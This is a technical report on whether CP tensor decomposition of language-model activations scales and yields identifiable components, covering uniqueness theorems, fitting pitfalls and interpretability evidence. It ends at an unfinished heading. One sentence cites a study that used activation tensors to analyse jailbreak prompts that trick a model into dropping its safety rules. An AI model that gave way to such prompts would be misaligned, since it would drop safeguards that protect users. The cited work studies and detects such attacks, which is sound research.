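# Tensor decomposition of language model activations: whether it scales, and how its components could be validated

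## What does a CP decomposition do with a language model's activations?

Tensor decomposition is a family of methods for breaking a table of numbers with three or more axes into simpler pieces. Psychologists and physicists developed the early versions, and *Tensor Decompositions and Applications* (Kolda and Bader, 2009) surveys their later spread to fields such as data mining and neuroscience. Some researchers now apply one of these methods, CP decomposition, to the numbers a language model computes while it reads a text. They hope each piece will match something the model represents, such as a topic or a grammatical role. What the method does to those numbers affects whether it can handle large models and whether its pieces are real.

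### Activations and the usual way to split them

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step then processes each token's list separately. Each step adds its result to the list it received. An activation is one token's list at one layer. Its length, written d, is the model's hidden dimension, and the d individual entries are also called hidden dimensions. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) uses LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with 32 layers and a d of 4,096, as its running example. For this model, a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

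A person can't make sense of 13 million numbers by reading them, so interpretability researchers look for parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps: split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. A single neuron, the obvious choice of part, often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Principal component analysis finds the main directions along which activations vary, but it cannot return more directions than there are hidden dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models store more features than that, each active only rarely, which is called superposition.

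The usual tool for finding such features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from one place in the model. Its first layer turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is the strength of one latent, and the second layer stores a direction for every latent. The active directions, each multiplied by its strength, must add up to roughly the original activation. A crosscoder does the same for several of the model's layers at once. Such dictionaries of directions were the most popular unsupervised way of splitting activations when Sharkey and colleagues wrote, but they had known faults. In one test, when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent dictionary, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained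 with a tenth of the computing power.

An SAE also takes its activations one at a time, and its training doesn't depend on whether two of them came from the same prompt or from the same position in different prompts. CP decomposition starts with the activations arranged by prompt and position.

### The formula

A tensor here is an array of numbers with any number of axes, called modes. A vector has one mode and a matrix has two. Stacking the activations of N prompts at one layer, each prompt T tokens long, gives a three-mode tensor with N × T × d numbers, where d is the number of hidden dimensions. X[i,t,k] is the number in hidden dimension k at position t of prompt i. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) built a tensor of this shape for each layer to study prompts that trick a model into dropping its safety rules.

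The outer product of two vectors a and b is the matrix whose entry in row i and column t is a[i] × b[t]. A third vector c extends the pattern to a three-mode tensor with entries a[i] × b[t] × c[k]. This is the simplest tensor there is, since N + T + d numbers are enough to generate all N × T × d entries. CP decomposition approximates the data by a sum of R such tensors:

X[i,t,k] ≈ Σ_r λ_r · a_r[i] · b_r[t] · c_r[k], with r running from 1 to R

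Each term is a component, and a_r, b_r and c_r are its factor vectors. If every factor vector has length one, the weight λ_r gives the component's size. R is the number of components and is called the rank. Strictly, a tensor's rank is the smallest number of terms that reproduces it exactly, but Ballard and Kolda (2025) note in *Tensor Decompositions for Data Science* that people use the word loosely for however many components they chose to fit.

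*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) presents CP as the simplest extension of the singular value decomposition of a matrix to more modes. Two differences matter for language models. CP does not force its directions to be at right angles to one another, as the singular value decomposition does. The rank of a tensor can also exceed the size of every mode (Ballard and Kolda give a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of rank 3), so CP is not limited to d components, which leaves room, at least in principle, for superposition.

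When the modes are prompts, positions and hidden dimensions, the factor vector c_r is a direction in activation space, the same kind of object as the direction of an SAE latent. The vector b_r is a profile along the text, with one number for each position. The vector a_r gives the component's strength in each prompt. A component can be stronger in one prompt than in another, but its profile along the text must have the same shape in all of them. Flipping the signs of two of the three vectors leaves the component unchanged, so a negative entry means little without the other two vectors.

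### An example by hand

Take two prompts, two positions, three hidden dimensions and two components, with both weights equal to 1:

- Component 1 has prompt vector (1, 2), position vector (1, 2) and hidden-dimension vector (1, 0, 1).
- Component 2 has prompt vector (3, 1), position vector (0, 1) and hidden-dimension vector (0, 1, 1).

At position 2 of prompt 1, component 1 contributes 1 × 2 × (1, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 2) and component 2 contributes 3 × 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (0, 3, 3). The activation there is their sum, (2, 3, 5). The same arithmetic fills the rest of the tensor:

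| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 3, 5) |
| Prompt 2 | (2, 0, 2) | (4, 1, 5) |

The third hidden dimension is 5 at position 2 of both prompts, but the 5 is 2 + 3 in prompt 1 and 4 + 1 in prompt 2. This difference isn't visible from that entry alone.

We can recover the two components from the table alone. At position 1, both activations are multiples of (1, 0, 1), in the ratio 1 to 2, so one component has direction (1, 0, 1) and prompt vector (1, 2). Position 2 must contain some multiple m of the same pattern, plus the other component. Subtracting m times the first column from the second leaves (2 − m, 3, 5 − m) for prompt 1 and (4 − 2m, 1, 5 − 2m) for prompt 2. A single component can produce both remainders only if they are multiples of each other. Comparing their first two entries gives 2 − m = 3 × (4 − 2m), so m = 2. The remainders are then (0, 3,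 3) and (0, 1, 1), so the other component has direction (0, 1, 1) and prompt vector (3, 1). These are the original components, and no other pair fits the table, apart from changes of order and scale.

The grid made this possible. If we treat the same four activations as a plain list, with no record of prompt or position, infinitely many pairs of directions fit them equally well. Principal component analysis would return a pair at right angles, but the true directions are 60 degrees apart.

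### Fitting by alternating least squares

Real data contain noise and far more than two components, so a computer has to search for the factor vectors. It looks for those that make the sum of squared differences between the tensor and its reconstruction as small as possible. With all the vectors unknown at once this is difficult, because they multiply one another. If two of the three modes stay fixed, however, what remains is ordinary linear regression. Alternating least squares, which Carroll and Chang and, separately, Harshman proposed in 1970, relies on this. Ballard and Kolda still describe it as the workhorse of the field. It goes as follows:

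1. Choose R and fill the factor vectors with random numbers.
2. Fix the position and hidden-dimension vectors. The outer product of b_r and c_r is now a known template, one for each component. For every prompt, regress its T × d numbers on the R templates. The R coefficients are that prompt's new entries in the vectors a_1 to a_R.
3. Fix the new prompt vectors and the hidden-dimension vectors, and solve for the position vectors in the same way.
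4. Fix the prompt and position vectors, and solve for the hidden-dimension vectors.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when a full round barely changes the error.

The usual practice, described in *Convergence of the alternating least squares algorithm for CP tensor decompositions* (2025), is to rescale the vectors to length one after each regression and store their lengths in the weights λ.

The small tensor above shows how a round corrects a mistake. Suppose the fit has the right hidden-dimension vectors and the right position vector for component 2, but has (1, 1) instead of (1, 2) as the position vector for component 1. For prompt 1, the regression in step 2 gives the two components strengths of 1.43 and 3.29, when the true values are 1 and 3. For prompt 2, it gives 2.86 and 1.57, when the true values are 2 and 1. Step 3 holds these strengths fixed and changes the position vector of component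 1 from (1, 1) to (0.70, 1.36). After this one pass, the second entry is 1.94 times the first, close to the correct ratio of 2. The vector is too short overall, but this does no harm because larger prompt strengths compensate.

No regression can increase the error. The procedure can still stop at a solution that no single step improves but that is not the best one available, so Ballard and Kolda strongly recommend several runs from different random starts. The components can't in general be found one at a time, by fitting the best one, subtracting it and fitting the next, as they can with a matrix, because the best one-component fit is generally not part of the best two-component fit. Changing R, the number of components, can therefore alter all of them.

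No general method exists for choosing R. People commonly raise it until the error stops falling by much. Ballard and Kolda illustrate this with fluorescence measurements on 18 chemical samples, mixed from three compounds in known amounts, at 251 emission and 21 excitation wavelengths. The relative error, which is the size of what the fit leaves out divided by the size of the tensor, was 45.2% with one component, 13.9% with two and 3.3% with three. A fourth component reduced it only to 2.9%. The sample vectors of the three-component fit came close to the true concentrations. This case is very favourable because the CP formula very nearly describes the physics: each compound emits light with its own fixed profile, in proportion to its concentration, and the contributions add up. No comparable law is known for a language model's activations.

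### Which modes to choose

Before fitting a CP decomposition, a researcher has to choose the tensor's axes, or modes. Tarasov and colleagues distinguish tensors whose modes have their own meaning from tensors made by folding a matrix into a convenient shape. Interpreting the factor vectors requires meaningful modes, and activations can be arranged along more than one set of them.

Neural recordings can be arranged much like a prompts × positions × hidden dimensions tensor, with trials in place of prompts, time steps in place of positions and neurons in place of hidden dimensions. Ballard and Kolda analysed recordings of 43 neurons over 200 time steps in 88 trials, in which a monkey moved a cursor to one of four targets through a brain–machine interface. They fitted ten components with no negative entries, leaving a relative error of 35%. Some components followed one target, others the start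 or end of a trial, and several mixed two targets. When they grouped the trials by the strengths of the ten components, all 88 fell into the right group for their target. The strengths together distinguished the targets, although individual components did not separate them cleanly. So a classifier's success on CP output does not show that any one component has a clear meaning.

The curators of the monkey recordings had also stretched or shrunk every trial so that the cursor reached its target at step 100. Text is hard to align this way because position 12 may be a verb in one prompt and a comma in the next.

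A second possibility is a tensor of tokens × layers × hidden dimensions, where each entry along the first mode is one token in its context. A component would then be a direction whose strength follows one fixed profile across layers, scaled by a different amount for each token. For example, a component might appear at layer 10 and persist to the last layer. Sharkey and colleagues report a suspicion that some representations span several layers, and this arrangement would suit such representations. But it assumes that a direction means the same thing at different layers. Each layer adds to what it received, which gives some reason to expect this but doesn't guarantee it.

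The third option is to design the prompts as a grid. A researcher might take 40 topics, phrase each in 10 styles, and keep only the activation at the last token, which gives a tensor of topics × styles × hidden dimensions. *Tensors and Their Subparts*, the opening chapter of Ballard and Kolda's book, takes as its prototype a similar layout of objects, features and scenarios that Cattell proposed in 1952. A component for formal tone would have similar values across topics and high values only for the formal styles. A component for medicine would have high values only for medical topics and similar values across styles. A component that varied across both topics and styles would point to something specific to a combination, such as legal topics in formal prose. This design probably makes the factor vectors easiest to interpret, and it removes the need to align token positions. However, the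 researcher has to choose in advance what can vary, and ordinary text does not come in complete grids.

### Tucker decomposition and the tensor ring

CP is strict about which vectors belong together: the prompt vector of component 1 only ever multiplies the position vector and the hidden-dimension vector of component 1. Tucker decomposition drops this rule. It keeps a separate set of vectors for each mode and lets every combination occur, in amounts that a small core tensor G records:

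X[i,t,k] ≈ Σ_p Σ_q Σ_s G[p,q,s] · A[i,p] · B[t,q] · C[k,s]

CP is the special case of Tucker in which the core G is zero except where p, q and s are equal. Tucker's extra freedom is useful for compression but makes the components harder to interpret, because one can mix the prompt vectors with one another, undo the mixing in the core, and get the same reconstruction from different vectors. Tarasov and colleagues therefore conclude that neither the vectors nor the core can be interpreted directly.

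A tensor ring assigns a small matrix to each prompt, position and hidden dimension. It rebuilds each entry of the tensor by multiplying the three corresponding matrices and summing the diagonal of the product. The better-known tensor train is the same chain of matrices with its ends left open. If all the matrices are diagonal, the ring reduces to CP. Otherwise, it has much the same weakness as Tucker, because inserting a matrix and its inverse between neighbouring matrices changes them without changing any entry of the tensor. CP doesn't allow this kind of mixing if the data meet certain conditions, which are often mild, and this is the main reason to prefer it for interpreting the components.

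## When does the data determine the components?

A component is only worth interpreting if no very different set of components fits the same activations equally well. Mathematicians have found conditions that guarantee this for CP when the tensor is an exact sum of components, but these conditions don't guarantee it for a fit to noisy data.

### Why a third mode removes the ambiguity

As the earlier example showed, a plain list of activations doesn't determine its directions. To see why, write the list as the rows of a matrix M and factorise it as M = AB. Each row of B is a direction, and A contains the strengths with which the activations use those directions. For any square matrix Q that has an inverse Q⁻¹,

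M = AB = (AQ)(Q⁻¹B)

so the strengths AQ and the directions Q⁻¹B rebuild M just as well. The activation (2, 3, 5) in the earlier example is 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1), but it is also 2.5 × (1, 1, 2) − 0.5 × (1, −1, 0). The same new pair of directions rebuilds the other three activations too. Statisticians call this freedom rotation ambiguity, although Q need not be a rotation. For a matrix of rank two or more, only strong extra requirements such as right angles between the components remove it, as *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) explains.

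CP removes this freedom by requiring the same position vectors and directions in every prompt. In the example, component 1 doubles from prompt 1 to prompt 2, while component 2 falls to a third. A mixture of the two neither doubles nor falls to a third, so it can't be a component of both prompts.

If each prompt's activations are written as a matrix with one row per position, the 2 × 2 matrix that turns prompt 1 into prompt 2 has rows (2, 0) and (10/3, 1/3). Its eigenvectors, the vectors that it scales without turning, are (1, 2), which it scales by 2, and (0, 1), which it scales by 1/3. These are the position vectors of the two components. They are unique up to scale because the two scaling factors differ. If both components had doubled, the matrix would have scaled every vector by 2, and the second prompt would have added no information.

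### Kruskal's condition

*More Factors than Subjects, Tests and Treatments* (Kruskal, 1976) greatly widened the conditions under which CP components were known to be unique. Surprisingly, they can be unique even when the number of components exceeds the length of every mode.

The condition that now carries Kruskal's name depends on a quantity called the k-rank. Put the R prompt vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix A, the position vectors in B and the hidden-dimension vectors in C. The k-rank of a matrix is the largest k for which every set of k columns is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Ordinary rank needs only one such set, so it can be higher. The columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 3 but k-rank 2, because the fourth is the sum of the first two. For three modes, the condition is

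k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2

If the condition holds, R is the tensor's true rank, and no other R components add up to the same tensor. Only the order of the components and the scaling of the vectors within each one remain free.

If two columns of a factor matrix are proportional, its k-rank is 1. *On Uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC* (ten Berge and Sidiropoulos, 2002) shows that the decomposition then cannot be unique, whatever the factors in the other two modes. For example, one component might represent French text and another accented letters, with strengths in the same ratio in every prompt. Together they contribute a ⊗ (b₁ ⊗ c₁ + b₂ ⊗ c₂), where a is their common prompt vector and ⊗ is the outer product. The sum in brackets is a matrix, so its two terms can be mixed as freely as in any matrix factorisation without changing the sum.

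With 1,000 prompts of 64 tokens each, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and R = 20, all three k-ranks are 20 if the 20 vectors in each mode are linearly independent. Their sum is 60, and the condition requires only 42. It would still hold if linear dependence among the position vectors reduced k_B to 2. Linear independence in every mode is always enough for uniqueness. *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (2025) states this as a corollary of Kruskal's theorem. After a fit with R = 20, a researcher can check for independence by computing the ranks of the three matrices of fitted vectors, though nearly dependent vectors are a warning sign even when the ranks are full.

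### More components than hidden dimensions

Twenty components can't describe much of what a language model represents. To find how many components the condition can cover, we can assume that the vectors have no accidental dependencies. The k-rank in each mode is then R or the length of the mode, whichever is smaller.

When there are more prompts than components, k_A equals R. If R is at most d, k_C also equals R, so the sum is 2R + k_B and the condition holds easily. If R is greater than d, k_C stays at d and the condition becomes R + 64 + d ≥ 2R + 2, or R ≤ d + 62. For d = 4,096, the limit is therefore 4,158 components. The limit for the tensor with only 1,000 prompts is 1,062.

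Adding 62 components to 4,096 is an increase of 1.5%, which leaves almost no room for superposition. By comparison, the GPT-4 dictionary mentioned earlier had 16 million latents. Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness, but ten Berge and Sidiropoulos proved that it is necessary only when there are two or three components. They gave two four-component examples that violate the condition and have identical ranks and k-ranks. Only one of them is unique, and they differ only in where the zeros fall in the factor vectors.

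Weaker conditions exist for generic uniqueness, which means uniqueness with probability one when the entries of the factor vectors come from continuous random distributions. Call the lengths of the three modes I, J and K, from shortest to longest. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*, prove that R components are generically unique if R ≤ (I − 1)(J − 1) and K is at least R. The proof requires I to be at least 3 and R to be at least J, but Kruskal's condition already covers smaller R. With 64 positions, 4,096 hidden dimensions and enough prompts, the limit is 63 × 4,095 = 257,985 components:

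| Prompts | Largest R under Kruskal's condition | Largest R under the generic condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,062 | 4,096 |
| 100,000 | 4,158 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 4,158 | 257,985 |

The longest mode is the hidden dimension in the first row and the number of prompts in the other two. Past 4,096 components, a researcher who relies on this condition therefore needs at least as many prompts as components. The figure of 4,096 for 1,000 prompts is probably too low. An older bound for complex-valued tensors, which Domanov and De Lathauwer list alongside their own, gives about 46,700. With 1,000 prompts, the decomposition cannot be unique beyond about 50,800 components, because the factor vectors would then have more free parameters than the tensor has entries.

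So in principle, the decomposition can be unique even with a good deal of superposition. But this result is for generic factor vectors, and a language model's factor vectors aren't random draws. Hundreds of components might have nearly the same flat profile across positions because their concepts are equally likely anywhere in a text. If two such profiles were exactly proportional, the two components could mix no matter how many prompts the researcher collected.

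### From exact tensors to noisy ones

All these theorems are about a tensor that exactly equals a sum of R components, but a tensor of real activations never does. Ten Berge and Sidiropoulos state that the residuals, the part of the data that the fit leaves out, play no role in their analysis. Uniqueness therefore means that the fitted tensor splits into R components in only one way. Another fitted tensor with nearly the same error may split into quite different components.

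Suppose two components have nearly proportional prompt vectors, (1, 2) and (1, 2.02). Because the vectors aren't exactly proportional, the decomposition can still be unique if the data has no noise. But changing both vectors to (1, 2.01) alters each component's contribution by at most half a percent, and the two components can then be mixed freely without changing their sum. Noise of that size is enough to make their directions arbitrary.

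Finding the components is a separate difficulty. In *Tensor Rank is NP-complete*, Håstad showed how to turn any logical formula of a standard kind, with n variables and m clauses, into a three-mode tensor. The tensor has rank 4n + 2m if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula, and a higher rank otherwise. A fast general method for finding the rank would therefore also determine whether such formulas can be satisfied, a problem with no known fast method. Tensor rank is thus NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Håstad's proof covered finite fields and the rational numbers. In *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, Hillar and Lim (2009) extended the result to real and complex numbers and proved that even the best approximation by a single component is NP-hard to find.

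These are worst-case results, and a tensor with a unique decomposition may be easier. *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem* (Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan) gives the first procedure that recovers the components of any exact tensor that satisfies Kruskal's condition. Its running time is roughly the sum of the mode lengths, raised to a power proportional to k, where k is 2R + 2 minus the sum of the two largest k-ranks. For the 20-component tensor, k is 42 − 40 = 2, and the procedure is fast in theory. With plenty of prompts, k stays at 2 until R reaches d, and each further component raises it by one. At 4,158 components k is 64, which makes the computation infeasible. No one yet knows whether another method would be fast for all such tensors. The procedure also needs exact data, so it does not replace alternating least squares for activations.

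Alternating least squares can get stuck at an inferior solution even when it fits a single component to a small tensor. An example is 2 e₁⊗e₁⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₂⊗e₂, with e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). The best fit is the first term, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the vectors of two modes start at (0.4, 1), solving for the third gives (0.32, 1) up to scale, and the next two updates give (0.26, 1) and (0.16, 1). The fit converges to the second term, which leaves a squared error of 4. With the matrix 2 e₁⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₂, the same procedure finds the larger term from any start that contains some e₁. Restarts help with a tensor this small, but they can't prove that no better solution exists.

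### When there is no best fit

With a matrix, a best approximation of any given rank always exists. With a tensor it may not. The standard example uses two vectors u and v that aren't proportional:

W = u⊗u⊗v + u⊗v⊗u + v⊗u⊗u

With u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), this is a tensor of two prompts, two positions and two hidden dimensions. Prompt 1 has the activations (0, 1) and (1, 0), and prompt 2 has (1, 0) and (0, 0). de Silva and Lim, in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, prove that W has rank 3, so no two components reproduce it. Now consider these two components, where n is any positive number:

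n (u + v/n)⊗(u + v/n)⊗(u + v/n) − n u⊗u⊗u

The largest term in the expansion of the first product is n u⊗u⊗u, which the second component cancels. The terms with one v add up to exactly W. The remaining terms, (u⊗v⊗v + v⊗u⊗v + v⊗v⊗u)/n and v⊗v⊗v/n², shrink as n grows.

| n | Size of component 1 | Size of component 2 | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.15 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 100.01 | 100 | 1% |
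| 1,000 | 1,000.00 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The error can be made arbitrarily small but never zero, so no two-component fit is the best. W has size 1.7. At n = 1,000, the fit consists of two nearly identical components of opposite sign, each almost 600 times as large as W. Neither component resembles any of the three terms used to build W, and more computing time only makes both components larger.

De Silva and Lim prove that whenever tensors of low rank approach one of higher rank, at least two of the components must grow without limit. They also show that the three-mode tensors without a best two-component fit, of which W is one, have positive volume, so a randomly chosen tensor can be one of them. No real 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of rank 3 has a best approximation of rank 2. Even a tensor that is an exact sum of R components can lose its best fit after a small disturbance, so noise can cause the problem.

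### Constraints and their costs

According to Tarasov and colleagues, researchers often impose non-negativity, orthogonality or sparsity on CP to make fitting more stable. De Silva and Lim's proofs suggest why constraints can ensure that a best fit exists. If all components stay below a fixed size, any sequence of ever better fits contains a subsequence whose vectors and weights converge. Their limit is also a sum of R components, so it is a best fit.

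Non-negativity provides such a limit, because a sum of non-negative terms allows no cancellation and no component can be larger than the fitted tensor. It suits quantities such as light intensities or the firing rates of neurons, but activations can be positive or negative. Requiring only the prompt and position vectors to be non-negative would allow for both signs, but it wouldn't stop the components from diverging. In the two-component approximation to W, the prompt and position vectors are already non-negative and the minus sign can go in the hidden-dimension vector, −u, so the components still diverge under this constraint.

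Another way is to split each hidden dimension into a positive and a negative half, so that all the entries are non-negative. But then the components' contributions no longer sum to the data. If two components contribute 3 and −2 to a hidden dimension, its value is 1, so the split data has 1 in the positive half and 0 in the negative half. The components' contributions to those halves are 3 and 2.

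Requiring components to be orthogonal in even one mode also prevents large cancelling components, because the squared sizes of the components then add up to the squared size of the fit. Imposing orthogonality on the hidden dimensions limits R to d, which excludes superposition, and would distort directions that are really 60 degrees apart, as in the earlier example. Imposing it on the prompts does not constrain the directions, but it misrepresents concepts that tend to occur together, such as medicine and chemistry.

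Regularisation adds a size penalty to the error, for example μ times the sum of the squared weights λ_r². Because the penalty would grow without limit if components diverged, a best solution exists again, without restricting the signs. However, the solution depends on μ. For the two components that approximate W, the squared error is about 3/n² and the penalty about 2μn². Their sum is smallest when n⁴ = 3/(2μ), which gives n ≈ 6 for μ = 0.001 and n = 35 for μ = 0.000001. Within this family of fits, the penalty stops the growth but leaves a cancelling pair whose size depends on the researcher's choice of μ. The penalty also shrinks genuine components.

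For activations, regularisation seems the least harmful of the three, since it requires no assumptions about signs or angles. Researchers who use it should still check for pairs of large, nearly opposite components.

### Too many components, or too few

The discussion so far takes R as given, but if R is too large, a component can split. In the earlier example, the first component has the direction (1, 0, 1). Replacing it with two components that keep its prompt and position vectors but have the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) gives the same tensor. So does using (5, 2, 1) and (−4, −2, 0), or any other pair that adds up to (1, 0, 1). A three-component fit to that two-component tensor therefore has infinitely many perfect solutions, and the directions of the two parts aren't meaningful individually. In noisy data, the extra component may instead fit some of the noise. Two components with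 the same profiles in two modes are a sign of splitting.

However, they don't prove that R is too large. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025), an informal post for interpretability researchers, points out that a structure too complex for one CP component takes many to represent. Lowering R would not simplify such a structure.

If R is too small, components merge. For the same example, the best single component that alternating least squares finds has the direction (0.65, 0.35, 1), which is 0.65 × (1, 0, 1) + 0.35 × (0, 1, 1). Its prompt vector is proportional to (0.87, 1), so it changes little between the prompts, although one of the true components doubles and the other falls to a third. A researcher would conclude that the two prompts hardly differ. The relative error is 26%, lower than the 35% that Ballard and Kolda accepted for their ten-component fit to the monkey recordings,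 so the error alone would not reveal the mistake. Diagnostics for choosing R and comparisons across restarts can catch some of these cases, but a merged component may appear in every run.

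## Do language model activations have the structure that CP assumes?

The uniqueness results apply to data that are close to a sum of CP components. Most of the evidence on whether a language model's activations meet this condition comes from studies that did not fit a CP decomposition.

### What a single component requires

A component has one direction and one profile along the text, and only the profile's scale can differ between prompts. Suppose a feature has direction c, and a table S lists its strength at each position, with one row per prompt. The feature then adds S[i,t] · c[k] to the tensor, and one component is enough only if all the rows of S are multiples of one another. A feature for French text might meet this condition, since its strength could be nearly constant along a French prompt and zero in the others. A feature for verbs does not, because verbs appear at different positions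 in different prompts. The verb is the third word of "The spy helped the poet" and the fourth word of "Yesterday the spy helped the poet", so the rows are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which are not multiples of each other.

If S has rank m, the feature needs m components, all with the direction c. A verb can appear at any position in ordinary text, so with 64 positions m can reach 64. Even if the earlier limit of 257,985 components applied, CP could then represent only about 4,000 such features, slightly fewer than the 4,096 hidden dimensions. The decomposition is also no longer unique, since components with the same direction can mix. Mixing may preserve the direction c, but it makes the 64 prompt vectors and position vectors arbitrary.

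### When positions don't line up

Misalignment can also give wrong directions without any warning. Take the small tensor from the beginning of the report, and swap the two positions of prompt 2:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 3, 5) |
| Prompt 2 | (4, 1, 5) | (2, 0, 2) |

These are the same four activations as before, and they are still sums of multiples of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Two CP components again fit the table perfectly, and no other pair does. But their directions are now proportional to (1, 0.24, 1.24) and (0.48, 1, 1.48), about 10 and 18 degrees from the true ones. Their position vectors are (1, 0.57) and (1, −10.57). Checking the error and the uniqueness of the solution therefore does not reveal that the directions are wrong.

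PARAFAC2, which Harshman proposed in 1972, lets one mode vary between slices of the tensor. Chemists use it for chromatography, where the same compound can reach the detector at slightly different times in different runs. If X_i is the matrix of prompt i's activations, with one row per position, the two models are

CP: X_i ≈ B D_i Cᵀ

PARAFAC2: X_i ≈ B_i D_i Cᵀ, where B_iᵀB_i is the same for every prompt

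The columns of C are the directions, the diagonal matrix D_i holds the strengths of the components in prompt i, and the columns of B or B_i are the position profiles. In PARAFAC2 every prompt has its own profiles, and prompts can differ in length. If the profiles were unconstrained, the model would be an ordinary matrix factorisation of one long list of activations, and its components would be just as ambiguous. The condition on B_iᵀB_i prevents this by requiring any two profiles to overlap by the same amount in every prompt, while still allowing them to move. The true components of the swapped table meet this condition, but PARAFAC2 would need more than two prompts to identify them uniquely.

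PARAFAC2 can represent a verb whose position varies between prompts, but pairs of features can cause problems. Suppose a four-token prompt contains one noun and a quotation that covers two tokens. The cosine between their position profiles is 0.71 if the noun is inside the quotation and 0 if it is outside. Because the cosine differs, PARAFAC2 can't represent both prompts exactly with one component for nouns and one for quotations. Such pairs are common in text. In its usual form, PARAFAC2 also allows no more components than there are positions in each prompt, so 64-token prompts limit it to 64 components.

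The other remedy is to choose prompts in which each position always has the same grammatical role. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses sentences of the form "the *subject* will *verb* the *object*", with 77 occupations as possible subjects and objects and five possible verbs. Subjects, verbs and objects can then themselves become modes, as in the crossed grids of topics and styles described earlier. However, the results hold for one sentence pattern and may not carry over to ordinary text.

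### Whether directions stay fixed across layers

In a tensor of tokens × layers × hidden dimensions, a CP component must keep one direction through all the layers and change only in strength. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) reports that the average length of an activation grows more than 100-fold across the layers of GPT-2. CP can represent this growth because a component's strength can grow across layers too. But the same relative error adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error when activations are 100 times as long, so the early layers would barely affect the fit unless the researcher rescaled each layer first.

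Song and Zhong also found that GPT-2's activations before and after the first layer are almost at right angles. The earlier content is still present, but the content the layer adds is much larger.

Later layers may fit CP's assumptions better. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved the outputs of neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward step, to other layers. An active neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed direction to the activation, and they found that these outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They also list several earlier studies in which representations appeared to change from layer to layer. The two findings are compatible, because a direction can keep its meaning while the model switches to a different direction to represent a concept.

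PARAFAC2 could help here if each layer is a slice and the directions can vary between layers. Each layer could then rotate the whole set of directions, as long as the angles between them stayed the same, which is a much weaker assumption than fixed directions. However, a component's relative strengths across tokens would still have to be the same at every layer, which rules out a feature that the model computes early for some tokens and late for others.

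### Separate parts that add up

The clearest evidence that activations divide into parts comes from small models trained on data with known parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, every process emitted one of three or four symbols. The model saw only a single token, numbered from 0 to 431, for the combination of all five symbols, so the data did not label the separate processes.

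To predict the next token well, a model has to track what the sequence so far reveals about each of the five processes. Each process takes two numbers to track, so tracking them separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. In a trained model with 120 hidden dimensions, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations. If the model had tracked the combinations, it would have taken 135 dimensions to hold that much of the variance. Each process had roughly its own plane, and the planes were nearly at right angles to one another. In a further test, some tokens were replaced with random ones, which makes separate tracking less accurate than joint tracking. Models still used about ten dimensions early in training and only later spread into more.

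The word "factored" can mislead here. The joint probability of the five processes' states is a product of five separate probabilities, but the activation does not contain that product. It contains a sum, with one term in each plane:

activation ≈ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅

CP does not decompose sums of this kind uniquely. In a crossed grid where row i fixes what the model has seen of process 1 and column j fixes what it has seen of process 2, the activation is u_i + v_j. The u_i lie in a plane, so CP needs two components for them, and neither can vary with j. The two components therefore have the same column vector, and mixtures of them fit equally well. The same applies to the v_j, so at best CP would separate the two planes and leave the directions within each plane arbitrary.

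CP would also need many components on the unaligned sequences that Shai and colleagues used. The strength along each of the ten dimensions changes across positions differently in every sequence, so with eight positions CP could need as many as 10 × 8 = 80 components. Shai and colleagues located the planes by holding four processes fixed and varying the fifth, which requires knowing the processes in advance. They say that finding such planes without that knowledge will take new tools.

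*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri et al., November 2026) extended the result to processes that respond to each other's outputs. In the main test, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that tracked one process with its value from a different sequence. This moved the model's predictions about 98% of the way to those the theory gives for the new value, though the method did not work for every process they tried. When they removed one process's outputs from the training data, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance rose from 16 to 27 on average, because what the model could infer about one process now depended on what it inferred about the other. Ordinary text leaves out most of what produced it, so it probably resembles this case more than the fully observed one. Ehrlich and colleagues also point out that the same process may divide into parts in more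 than one way.

Both studies used small models and synthetic data. Researchers have also looked for similar geometry in Gemma, a family of pretrained models.

### Products in a model of Othello

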